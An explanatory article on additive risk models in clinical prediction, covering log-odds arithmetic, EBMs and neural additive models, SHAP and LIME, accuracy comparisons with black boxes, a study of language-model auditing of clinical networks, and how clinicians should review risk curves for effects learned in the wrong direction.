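# Additive risk models in healthcare: checking coefficients and risk curves with clinicians, and correcting effects learned in the wrong direction

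## How an additive model adds up a patient's risk

An additive risk model computes a patient's risk of some outcome, such as death or a return to intensive care, by adding up separate contributions. Each contribution comes from one feature, which is a recorded fact about the patient, such as age, a blood test result, or a diagnosis. Additive models range from scorecards that doctors total at the bedside, through logistic regression, which is widely used in medical statistics, to machine-learning models that fit a flexible curve for every feature. Statisticians call the general form the generalized additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s.

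The additive form appeals to hospitals because each contribution is calculated separately and then added to the others. A clinician can therefore inspect how a model handles asthma without having to understand how it handles age. This inspection is necessary because a model trained on hospital records can learn effects that contradict medical knowledge. In the best-known example, asthma lowered the risk of death predicted by a pneumonia model. Judging such an effect, and working out how a correction would change a patient's predicted risk, takes simple arithmetic that is easy to get wrong.

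### Probability, odds and log-odds

Risks are probabilities, and probabilities are awkward to add. A patient at 95% has no room for another ten percentage points. Additive models for yes-or-no outcomes therefore do their adding on a different scale. If p is the probability of the outcome, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a risk of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

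log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Log-odds have no floor and no ceiling. Once all the contributions are in, the sigmoid function turns the total, s, back into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a paper on pneumonia deaths and hospital readmissions that later clinical work on these models regularly cites, give a conversion table. Here is part of it, with a column for the odds:

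| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
| −3 | 0.050 | 4.7% |
| −2 | 0.135 | 11.9% |
| −1 | 0.368 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| +1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |

A total of zero means a 50% risk, which would be very high for a pneumonia patient. In both data sets, roughly one patient in ten had the outcome, and a 10% risk corresponds to a total of about −2.2. Negative totals are therefore normal in medicine, and a patient at −2 has a somewhat higher risk than average.

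Adding 1 to a patient's log-odds always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, but the change in probability depends on the starting log-odds. Going from −4 to −3 adds about 3 percentage points of risk, while going from −1 to 0 adds about 23.

### From a straight line to a curve

Logistic regression is the simplest model on this scale. It multiplies each feature's value by a fixed number, the coefficient, and adds up the results:

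ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bD·xD

The intercept b0 is the starting level. A coefficient of 0.03 per year of age would add 0.3 to the log-odds for every decade. Since e^0.3 is about 1.35, the odds would rise by about 35% per decade. Medical papers usually report the exponentiated coefficient, called the odds ratio.

A single coefficient can only describe a straight line. Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021), who predicted deaths in hospital after surgery in *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, point to blood pressure as a feature that a straight line does not suit. Anaesthetists worry when it is too low and also when it is too high, but logistic regression can only treat higher pressure as always raising the risk or always lowering it. The usual solution is to cut the feature into ranges and give each range its own coefficient. This works, but somebody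 has to choose the cut points by hand.

The generalized additive model replaces each straight line with a function of any shape:

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fD(xD)

Here y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, so its expected value E[y] is the probability of the outcome. The function g, called the link, converts that probability to the scale on which the contributions are added; for yes-or-no outcomes it is the log-odds formula above. Each f is a risk curve, the plot of one feature's contribution against the feature's value, known in the technical literature as a shape function. Cui, Fritz and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Factored Generalized Additive Model for Clinical Decision Support* that the general model becomes logistic regression when f(x) = b·x for every feature.

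Some effects will not fit into a sum of single-feature curves. In the pneumonia data of Caruana and colleagues, predicted risk rose with age among patients without cancer, while among cancer patients it was highest in the youngest. No age curve plus cancer curve can reproduce that, because the age curve has to be the same for everybody. The remedy is to add terms that depend on two features at once:

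g(E[y]) = b0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

A pairwise term is plotted as a heat map instead of a line, so people can still inspect it. Forty-six features make 1,035 possible pairs, of which Caruana and colleagues kept ten. Each pair makes the model harder to read, because anyone who wants the whole effect of age must read the age curve together with every heat map that includes age.

With that reservation, additive models are decomposable, which means that the prediction is exactly the sum of terms that a person can compute, plot or delete one at a time. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) stress in *Neural Additive Models* that the plotted curves are an exact description of the model. An explanation that a second method produces after training is only an approximation. A large ensemble of ordinary decision trees has no asthma curve to plot, because the effect of asthma varies with everything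 else about the patient.

### One invented patient

Suppose an additive model for pneumonia deaths has an intercept of −3.0. An elderly patient arrives with a raised blood urea nitrogen (a waste product that builds up when the kidneys struggle), an ordinary respiratory rate and a history of asthma. The model looks up four contributions:

| Term | Contribution | Running total | Risk at that point |
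|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.0 | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Age | +0.5 | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Blood urea nitrogen | +0.4 | −2.1 | 10.9% |
| Respiratory rate | −0.1 | −2.2 | 10.0% |
| Asthma | −0.6 | −2.8 | 5.7% |

The total is −2.8 and the predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e^2.8), or 5.7%.

The asthma term always lowers the log-odds by 0.6, but the change in percentage points depends on the order in which the terms are added. In the table, where asthma comes last, it lowers the risk from 10.0% to 5.7%, a little over four points. Had it come first, it would have lowered the risk from 4.7% to 2.7%, about two points. In any order, the final risk is 5.7% and the asthma term multiplies the odds by e^(−0.6), or 0.55. For this reason, people who work with these models plot contributions in log-odds, even though clinicians don't think in log-odds at the bedside.

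### How each family arrives at its numbers

Point scores are the coarsest additive models and the easiest to use, because a doctor only has to add a few small whole numbers and needs no computer. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (Profitlich and Sonntag, 2019) gives the example of an airway score from 0 to 12, where 4 or more indicates a risk of difficult intubation. Panels of experts drew up most such scores by agreement. RiskSLIM, a program by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, instead finds the points from data. It searches for the small set of features and whole-number weights that best predicts the outcome, and gives every other feature a weight of zero. Profitlich and Sonntag, who aimed for models of five to seven features, built a web page around RiskSLIM for kidney specialists at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The specialists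 could use it to ask, for instance, which patients were likely to reject a transplant within a week.

RiskSLIM converts points to risk with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(bias − score)), so one point is one unit of log-odds. A yes-or-no item on a RiskSLIM card either leaves the odds unchanged or multiplies or divides them by at least 2.7. None of the invented patient's four contributions is large enough to appear on such a card unchanged.

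Logistic regression does not require the coefficients to be whole numbers. The software chooses one coefficient for each feature, setting them all together to make the recorded outcomes as probable as possible under the model.

Splines were the first tool for fitting whole curves. A spline is a chain of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly, and the fitting procedure penalises wiggles. The classic procedure is called backfitting. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes it as fitting one feature's curve at a time to the error left by the other curves, while holding those fixed, and cycling through the features repeatedly. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found that these smooth curves caught the broad trends but missed detail that tree-based curves showed, and that their accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression.

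The tree-based curves come from explainable boosting machines, or EBMs. A decision tree splits patients at thresholds ("urea above 30?") and assigns a number to each group. Ordinary boosting builds thousands of small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it, and each tree can use whichever features help most. In an EBM, each tree uses only one feature, so the trees for age add up to a curve for age. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the training procedure, which grows a shallow tree on the first feature, computes the remaining error, grows a tree on the second feature to predict that error, and continues through the list before starting another round with the first feature.

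Each tree contributes only a small part of the final curve. *InterpretML* (2019), which introduced the software most people use for EBMs, says that this very low learning rate keeps the order of the features from mattering, and that cycling through the features reduces the problems caused by overlap between them. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (2022), Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues explain that the algorithm trains the single-feature curves first, then fits the pairwise terms to the remaining error. Modelers often repeat the whole fit on random resamples of the patients and average the results. Caruana and colleagues did this a hundred times and drew the spread between the repeats as error bars on each curve. After training, the trees are no longer needed, because the finished model is a set of lookup tables whose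 values are added together.

A neural additive model (NAM) gives each feature its own small neural network, which takes in one number, such as the patient's urea level, and outputs one number. Training adjusts the weights of all the networks together to reduce the error of the sum of their outputs. Lee and colleagues used this design on 59,985 surgical records, with fifty hidden units for each continuous feature, and *Predicting heart transplant outcomes using explainable artificial intelligence* applies the same design to transplant registries.

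Networks of this kind tend to produce smooth curves, as splines do. Agarwal and colleagues designed a unit called the ExU to let the curves jump where the data jump, but Zhang and colleagues note that in later work standard units seem to do better in practice. The stronger argument for NAMs is that they train like any other neural network, so a developer can change the training objective without inventing a new algorithm.

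### Ranking patients and getting the level right

One common measure for comparing such models is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The best network of Lee and colleagues reached 0.921, so given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, it would assign the higher risk to the one who died about 92 times in 100.

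AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Adding 1 to every patient's log-odds leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but it raises the invented patient's predicted risk from 5.7% to 14.2%. This shift destroys calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 57 of every 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 5.7% die.

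In the surgical study, fewer than 1% of patients died, so Lee and colleagues gave each death a hundred times the weight of a survival to keep the training from ignoring the deaths. This is a reasonable way to get a good ranking, but it also raises the predicted odds, by as much as a factor of a hundred, unless somebody corrects for it afterwards. They report AUC and average precision, which depend only on ranking and would be the same with or without that correction. They also propose showing the predicted probability to clinicians, which would require a separate check on calibration.

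### What a minus sign means

The invented patient's respiratory rate contributed −0.1, but this does not support the conclusion that breathing at this rate protects against death.

The trouble is that data fix only the sum of the curves. Zhang and colleagues give the two-feature case: for any constant Δ,

f1(x1) + f2(x2) = (f1(x1) + Δ) + (f2(x2) − Δ)

so one can raise the first curve, lower the second by the same amount and have the identical model. The height of a curve is therefore arbitrary until somebody fixes a convention. The usual one is centring. The software subtracts from each curve its average over the training patients, which makes every curve average zero, and moves the difference into the intercept. After centring, a contribution of −0.1 means that this patient's respiratory rate puts them slightly below the average patient on that one term.

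The slope of a feature's curve gives the direction of its effect. In the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, the age curve climbs from about 50 onwards but stays below zero until about 70, so age contributes negatively to a 60-year-old's score even though risk is rising with age at that point. For a yes-or-no feature, the effect is the difference between the contributions of its two values. Suppose one patient in ten in the training data has asthma. If asthma contributes −0.6, centring makes the absence of asthma contribute about +0.07, so the scores of two patients who differ only in asthma are 0.67 apart.

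Another reason for centring, given by both Caruana and colleagues and Agarwal and colleagues, is that it lets people delete a curve without biasing the predictions. Deleting a centred curve preserves the average log-odds, but it preserves the average risk only approximately because the sigmoid is curved. For example, if a term contributes +1 for one patient and −1 for another, and the intercept is −3, their risks are 11.9% and 1.8%, which average 6.9%. Deleting the term gives both patients a risk of 4.7%. The gap is small in a model with weak terms, but after deleting a strong one it makes sense to reset the intercept so that the average predicted risk again matches the observed rate.

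Neural additive models can also mislead people who read the weights instead of the curves. In the design of Lee and colleagues, each continuous feature's network ends in a tanh function, which keeps its output h(x) between −1 and 1. The final layer multiplies that output by a weight w to give the feature's contribution, w·h(x). If the respiratory rate network outputs −0.5 and its weight is +0.2, the contribution is −0.1. A network that outputs +0.5 with a weight of −0.2 also contributes −0.1. If the two networks' outputs are always equal in size and opposite in sign, the contributions match for every patient.

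Such mirror images always exist in this design because the tanh function is odd, meaning that tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general rule that, with an odd function, negating a unit's incoming weights and bias along with its output weight leaves the result unchanged. Training begins from random weights and may end in either version, so only the product of the output weight and the tanh term shows the direction of a feature's effect. A negative output weight alone is no evidence that a feature lowers risk, and reversing the negative weights would turn correct curves upside down.

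The sign of the weight does show the direction for yes-or-no features in Lee and colleagues' model, because they connected those features straight to the final layer, with no network in between. Agarwal and colleagues trained one model on several synthetic tasks at once, some of which contained a function h and others −h. A single network can fit both kinds of task by using output weights of opposite sign. Comparing the two weights then shows that one curve is the other upside down, but which of them rises still depends on h.

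### What a risk curve does not show

Even a properly centred and correctly read curve describes a pattern among patients, not what would happen if a doctor changed the feature. In the surgical model, the presence of an arterial line, a catheter that monitors blood pressure from inside an artery, added 0.99 to the log-odds of death for both of the patients whom Lee and colleagues present in detail, nearly tripling the odds. They point out that leaving the line out would not necessarily have saved anyone. The line is probably associated with death because anaesthetists place it in patients they are already worried about.

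Cui and colleagues are less cautious. They count "actionable" curves as an advantage of additive models, and suggest using them to decide which way, and how far, to move a patient's vital signs during an operation. However, their curves are also fitted to records from one hospital, where clinicians chose each treatment in response to the patient's condition. Such a curve can show an anaesthetist that patients with a certain blood pressure fared worse. Finding out whether raising the pressure would have helped them requires a trial, or a causal analysis based on assumptions that the curve does not supply.

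Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model also changes the curves of correlated features. Zhang and colleagues describe the extreme case of two identical features. One model may use only the first and another only the second, yet both make the same predictions, so a feature can have a steep curve in one model and a flat curve in the other.

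## Choosing between an additive model and a black box explained afterwards

A hospital team that wants to predict deaths from pneumonia can fit an additive model and read its risk curves. It can also fit a black box and use a second method to explain the predictions. A black box is a model too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, such as a deep neural network or a large ensemble of trees. Many teams prefer the black box because it lets them use whichever model predicts best. Whether they can still check the model's effects against medical knowledge depends on what the explanation method calculates. The two best-known explanation methods are SHAP and LIME.

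### What SHAP computes

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature a value for a single prediction. The values come from Shapley's formula in game theory, which divides a payout fairly among players. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains that the features are the players and the payout is the difference between the prediction for this patient and the average prediction.

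To find each share, imagine revealing the patient's features to the model one at a time and noting how far the output moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Take an invented black box with two features:

| Features revealed | Model's average output (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| None | −2.2 |
| Age only | −1.8 |
| Urea only | −1.9 |
| Age and urea | −0.9 |

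Age adds 0.4 if it comes first and 1.0 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.7. Urea adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.6. The two values add up to the whole gap of 1.3.

The 0.7 for age is the sum of age's own effect, 0.4, and half of the extra 0.6 from the combination of age and urea. SHAP gives the other half to urea, on top of urea's own 0.3. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) proves that any model can be broken down into single-feature, pairwise and higher-order terms, and that the SHAP values are weighted sums of those terms. A second patient of the same age but with normal urea would therefore get a different SHAP value for age. When a black box's SHAP values for age are plotted against age, the points form a cloud, and the reader cannot tell from the plot which other features cause the spread.

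In an additive model without pairwise terms, age adds the same amount whatever order SHAP reveals the features in, as long as the software fills in the hidden features without regard to the known ones. SHAP then returns the centred risk curve for age, which the team already had.

Real software also has to approximate. A model that expects 46 features cannot run on age alone, so the software has to fill in the other 45. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) defines the ideal through conditional expectations, which here means the average output among patients of that age. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, instead assumes that the features are independent and that the model is linear. Under independence, the software may combine one patient's very high urea with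 another's normal creatinine and run the black box on a patient who could hardly exist. The software also samples subsets of features, because 46 features have about 70 trillion subsets and exact Shapley values are NP-hard, meaning that no known method computes them efficiently for every model.

### What LIME computes

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction made by a black box. To explain the prediction for one patient, LIME generates artificial patients who resemble that patient, runs the black box on each, and fits a short linear model to the outputs. The features with the largest coefficients become the explanation. This step does not use the recorded outcomes, because the linear model is meant to reproduce the black box's outputs, not to predict deaths.

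LIME samples the neighbours at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among several sources of uncertainty in the resulting explanation. The explanation also depends on the width of the neighbourhood. Suppose a black box has learned that both low and high blood pressure are dangerous. For a patient slightly above the safest pressure, a narrow neighbourhood gives a gentle upward slope, while a wide one that includes more of the low side may give a flat or downward slope. Neither slope would show a clinician that risk rises in both directions. Unlike SHAP, LIME also does not guarantee that its feature contributions add up to the prediction.

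LIME approximates the black box. Exactly computed SHAP values correctly divide one prediction among the model's inputs under a particular rule, but very different models can produce the same division. A risk curve, by contrast, is the table of numbers that the additive model looks up when it makes a prediction.

### The argument for models that need no explaining

The best-known case against explaining black boxes is Rudin's (2018) *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a user who knows that it is wrong for one patient in ten does not know which patients those are.

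An explanation can even reproduce a model's outputs from features that the model never uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

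This reasoning works well against LIME and other imitations. It is weaker against SHAP, because nobody proposes to replace a model with its SHAP values. SHAP does lose detail, so Rudin's suggestion to call such output "summaries of predictions" is fair. The loss can be serious. The usual SHAP importance plot averages the values without their signs, and this hid a reversed effect in a bladder cancer model discussed later.

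Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, published in Science, agree with Rudin about explanations but do not ask hospitals to give up black boxes. They call what a clinician gains from an after-the-fact rationale "ersatz understanding", and point out that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation. For a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, they think accuracy matters more than understanding, and they want regulators to demand well-designed clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. They favour readable models mainly where fairness is at stake, as when predictions of kidney damage are used to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, similarly advocate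 rigorous internal and external validation and caution against making explainability a requirement for clinical use.

Validation on hospital records doesn't protect against the asthma problem. If asthmatic patients in the records survived more often, a model that predicts this will score better, both in its own hospital and in any other that treats asthmatic patients the same way. A trial in which the model guides care could expose the harm, but only after some patients had suffered it, whereas reading the asthma curve takes a few minutes.

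More recent guidance allows both approaches. Zhang, Xu and Smith (2026), in *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models*, accept explanations of black boxes if the team tests their stability, for instance by repeating the SHAP analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the patients. An explanation fails the test if influential features change rank or direction. They still want a readable model as a benchmark whenever it performs comparably. A stability test will catch noise, but it will miss a reversed effect that is firmly present in the data, because the effect will be reversed in nearly every resample. Their guidance therefore also has the team compare the influential features with medical knowledge, as a clinician does when reading a risk curve.

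### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth where the data are structured and the features are meaningful. In her own project on electrical grid failures in New York, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and repairing the data. Recent comparisons on clinical tables mostly bear her out, provided that the additive model has curves and, preferably, some pairwise terms. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, report these AUCs on two collections of intensive care records:

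| Model | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.796 | 0.772 |
| EBM, single-feature curves | 0.835 | 0.809 |
| NAM, single-feature curves | 0.834 | 0.813 |
| EBM with pairwise terms | 0.848 | 0.821 |
| NAM with pairwise terms | 0.843 | 0.825 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, black box) | 0.844 | 0.819 |
| NODE (neural network, black box) | 0.843 | 0.828 |

Replacing straight lines with curves gains about four points of AUC, and moving from single-feature curves to XGBoost gains about one more. Adding pairwise terms to the curves closes that one-point gap. The reported spread on MIMIC-II is about 0.01, so the order of the top four models there is weak evidence that one is better than another.

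*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested the question more formally, using a margin of 0.005, fixed in advance, for calling a model no worse than a rival. With one of its feature sets, an EBM scored 0.8430, XGBoost 0.8430, CatBoost (another boosted-tree program) 0.8439 and TabICL 0.8440. The EBM stayed within the margin against every competitor. Scoring 88,413 survey respondents took the EBM a tenth of a second and TabICL about nineteen minutes on a graphics processor.

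TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a newer kind of large network trained in advance on many other tables. It takes a hospital's past patients as input and needs no further fitting. These models have made XGBoost a less certain benchmark. Across 49 classification tables from various fields, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.854 for the foundation model TabPFN and 0.828 for XGBoost. Results on clinical tables are mixed. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 beat XGBoost on diabetes data by 0.842 to 0.828, but lost on MIMIC by 0.792 to 0.819 and on eICU, another intensive care database, by 0.759 to 0.792. Neither comparison includes an additive model. Given these scores, an EBM that matches XGBoost is probably close to the best available on large intensive care tables, but this is less certain on small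 tables.

Additive models are much less accurate than black boxes when features interact strongly. Xiong and colleagues built a simulation in which the outcome follows x − ½ + sin(4πx) for half the cases and x − ½ − sin(4πx) for the other half, with a second feature marking which half a case belongs to. The NAM fits a single curve for x to both halves, so the two waves cancel and the curve is little more than a straight line. On a dataset of house prices, where the combination of features plausibly matters a great deal, the typical error of the EBM was 0.559 with single-feature curves and 0.492 with pairwise terms, against 0.443 for XGBoost. A team can fit a black box alongside the additive model and treat a gap of more than a point or two of AUC as a sign that a pairwise term is missing.

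Xiong and colleagues' own model nearly matches XGBoost on house prices, at 0.451. It uses several small networks for each feature and mixes them in proportions that depend on the other features. A feature's contribution therefore no longer depends on its own value alone, so its plot shows a band of possible contributions, with no single curve to correct.

Additive models are poorly suited to images because nearly all the information lies in combinations of pixels. A single pixel has no medical meaning, so a radiologist could learn nothing from its risk curve. Babic and colleagues name image recognition and genetic sequence analysis as areas where insisting on simple models may mean a real loss of accuracy. Rudin believes designers can build some interpretability into image models as well, but the additive form is not the way to do it.

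### Additive models for clinical notes

Free text looks equally unsuitable until one divides it into parts that mean something. K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), in *Additive Large Language Models for Semi-Structured Text*, do this with a model called CALM. It splits an admission note into sections, such as the chief complaint and the medical history, and passes each section separately through the same language model. A small output layer of its own turns each section into a contribution, and the total is

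z = (1/M) · (ℓ1 + ℓ2 + … + ℓM) + b

where M is the number of sections, ℓ the contribution of each and b a constant. The familiar conversion then turns z into a probability. Since no section can influence how the model processes another, the contributions are exact in the same sense as those of a NAM.

K and colleagues compared CALM with unrestricted language models, which process the whole note at once, on 9,773 test patients, of whom 1,020 died. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the patients who die are at the top of the model's risk ranking. Random guessing would score about 0.10. The largest model, with eight billion parameters, scored 0.532 when unrestricted and 0.496 as CALM. The corresponding AUCs were 0.874 and 0.862. Training CALM to imitate the unrestricted model raised its precision-recall score to 0.517. On a second data set of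 long discharge notes, CALM did as well as the unrestricted models or slightly better.

The loss of accuracy is modest, but the model's readability is limited. A clinician can see that the section on the present illness raised the risk, but not why, because the reason remains inside a language model. K and colleagues also tried a finer division, in which another language model first turns each note into fifty questions and answers. The plots from this version showed that CALM assigned different risks to two answers with the same meaning, "Room air" and "Room air (RA)". Finding this inconsistency is useful, but K and colleagues state that CALM offers no mechanism for correcting the model's behaviour.

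### Exact weights that experts misread

People may misjudge the effect of the numbers they are shown, even when the model uses exactly those numbers. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a feature with a coefficient of 1.61. If the feature rises by one unit, Alice's risk goes from 10% to 36% and Bob's from 25% to 63%, which few people would guess from the coefficient.

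Dervovic and colleagues then tested AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, the bank JPMorgan Chase, and analysed the answers of 36. Participants saw the coefficients of two-feature models and one worked prediction, and had to say which way and by how much the prediction would move if one feature changed. When asked about the size of the change in the logistic models, participants most often answered "don't know", followed by wrong answers, and few answered correctly. For models that added up probabilities directly, most answers were right. Success rates for the two kinds of model differed by between 23 and 50 percentage points on the size of the change, and by 3 to 16 points on its direction.

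The test was harder than real use because the participants weren't told what kind of model they were looking at. Still, it suggests that people reading an additive model judge the sign of an effect more reliably than its size. Reviewers looking for reversed effects rely mainly on the sign, but to decide how large a correction should be, they need the risks calculated as percentages.

Dervovic and colleagues address this by replacing the sigmoid with a straight line, so that each unit of log-odds always adds about 19 percentage points to the predicted risk. The line reaches zero at log-odds of about −2.6, which corresponds to a true risk of 7%. The invented pneumonia patient at −2.8 would have a predicted risk of death of exactly zero. This may be acceptable in credit models, on which they tested the idea, but not in a model that predicts rare deaths.

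### Auditing a black box by experiment

*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence against the need for readable models. In this simulation study, Liu and Yang asked whether a large language model could find out what a clinical neural network had learned. Earlier demonstrations had not shown whether success came from reading a network's weights or from running calculations on it, so they separated the two.

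They trained networks of 353 to 38,401 weights on simulated groups of 20,000 patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst artery. Each patient had ten ordinary clinical features and, for most of the networks, ten made-up laboratory values about which there was no medical knowledge. In some data sets they planted one extra relationship, in which risk rose either once a certain laboratory value passed 6 or only when two values were both high. Other data sets had no planted relationship and served as null controls.

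The main auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had to write a short formula that imitated the network. It received the weights as text with no tools, a calculator with the weights, or a calculator that returned only the network's predictions for any patients the auditor chose. A planted relationship counted as found if the formula included it with the right sign and at least half its strength.

Without tools, Astra found the planted relationship in all 12 runs on the smallest of these networks, but when the network had 3,457 weights, it found the two-value relationship in only one of three runs. With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, including those on the largest network, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on null networks. Access to the weights made no measurable difference. The formulas explained 92% to 98% of the variation in the network's log-odds whether Astra had the weights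 or only the predictions.

In a test closer to a real fault, Liu and Yang trained a network on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. Real records might have this error if families take dying relatives home. With the calculator, Astra identified the group almost exactly in all six runs, including three in which it had only the network's predictions. It raised one false alarm in six runs on a control network trained on correct records.

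Liu and Yang also ran the audit without a language model. A script that searched combinations of up to three yes-or-no features and an age limit found the group in under a second, again from predictions alone, although it put the age limit at 70. A simpler script, based on a regression tree, missed the group. The successful script had an advantage over Astra, because Liu and Yang designed its search knowing what kind of group they had planted, whereas Astra had to devise its own search.

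These results weaken the claim that nobody can find out what a black box has learned. A hospital could run such an audit on a vendor's model without receiving the model file. But the faults were simple and planted, the data were simulated, and the networks were small and smooth, with at most twenty inputs. Liu and Yang did not test boosted trees or use real records. Most conditions had only three runs, and even 39 successes out of 39 are compatible with a true success rate of about 91%.

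The audit could also miss effects learned in the wrong direction. Astra looked for groups whose predicted risk differed from that of an additive model it had fitted to the network. If a network had learned that asthma lowers everyone's risk by the same amount, the fitted model would contain that effect too, so the audit would not flag it. The formula from the first task would show the effect, but someone with medical knowledge would still have to notice that it was wrong. For the null networks, Astra's formulas also included three to eight small wiggles per run, which were real features of the networks but did not reflect anything about patients.

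### Whether only a readable model can be repaired

The black box did worse when the fault had to be corrected. Liu and Yang asked for edited weights that would raise the log-odds of the women farmers over 65 by 1.6 without changing those of other patients. With the calculator, Astra raised the women's log-odds by about 1.5, but also shifted those of other patients by 0.2 on average. A script did slightly better, raising the women's log-odds by 1.5 and shifting the others by 0.13. Retraining the network towards the target changed 207 of its 209 parameters and raised the women's log-odds by only 1.2. In one version of the task without tools or a stated tolerance, Astra added 0.8 to every patient's log-odds, which minimised the largest error for any one patient but left the gap between the women and everyone else unchanged.

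However, the team could have made the correction outside the network, with one line of code that adds 1.6 to the final log-odds of women farmers over 65. This would have met the request exactly, and it would work with any model. A team that knows which group is affected and by how much can therefore make a precise repair even when the model isn't readable.

The case for an additive model is stronger when the fault lies in the effect of a feature. A team could remove the effect of asthma from a black box by entering "no asthma" for every patient, but the predictions for asthmatic patients would then change by different amounts, depending on how the model had combined asthma with other features. In an additive model with no pairwise asthma term, deleting the asthma contribution changes every asthmatic patient's log-odds by the same known amount. The team can plot the curve before and after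 the change, and calculate every patient's new risk before anyone uses the model.

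## Preparing and running the clinical review

A team can plot every effect in an additive model, but the plots help only if somebody with medical knowledge reads them and knows what to do about one that looks wrong. A workable review runs in this order:

1. State the decision that the model will serve, and the point in a patient's care at which someone will make it.
2. Have clinicians write down, for each feature, which way they expect risk to move and roughly what shape the curve should have, before they see any results.
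3. Show them each curve with the number of patients at each value and an uncertainty band.
4. Have each reviewer record "agree", "disagree" or "unsure" alone.
5. Discuss every curve on which somebody disagreed or was unsure, and write down the outcome and the reason.

None of the studies described below compared this whole sequence with a less formal review. Several tested parts of it, and some had problems because they skipped a step.

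### The decision comes first

The decision a model supports determines which information it may use. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a model meant to help emergency doctors decide which children need a CT scan after a blow to the head. The first version had an AUC of 0.92, partly because it used any mention of a brain bleed in the notes. Doctors usually learn of a brain bleed from the scan, but the team found that many of the children had come from another hospital already diagnosed. A brain bleed raises the probability of a brain injury, so a reviewer who checked only the direction of the effect would have missed the problem.

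The correct direction of an effect also depends on the decision the model will support. A negative asthma effect may correctly describe who died of pneumonia under the hospital's usual care. If the model will be used to decide who can safely go home, the same effect is a sign error, meaning its direction is the opposite of the one that should guide the decision.

A vague purpose makes it hard to decide how bad a curve must be to justify removing it. Hegselmann and colleagues, who built the model of readmission to intensive care, reported that this decision was a major problem in their review because most curves had something wrong with them. They thought a clear application scenario would have allowed more specific rules.

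### Writing expectations down before seeing the curves

For the pneumonia model, one clinician's sheet might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Feature | Expected direction | Rough shape | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Risk rises | Nearly flat until middle age, then steeper | Sure |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Risk rises | Flat in the normal range, then climbing | Sure |
| Respiratory rate | Risk rises at both ends | Lowest at ordinary rates | Fairly sure |
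| Asthma | Risk rises | Yes or no | Fairly sure |

With this sheet on file, an asthma contribution of −0.6 is a disagreement before anyone has had the chance to explain it.

The order matters because people can find a plausible story for almost any curve once they have seen it. Suppose predicted risk falls as creatinine, another marker of kidney function, rises. A reviewer can say that doctors treat patients with failing kidneys more aggressively. If predicted risk had risen instead, the same reviewer could have said that kidney failure is dangerous. Both statements are true, so neither is evidence that the curve is correct. Hegselmann and colleagues report that members of the readmission team noticed they tended to construct explanations without clear evidence, and that they trusted the model more when a curve was harder to interpret.

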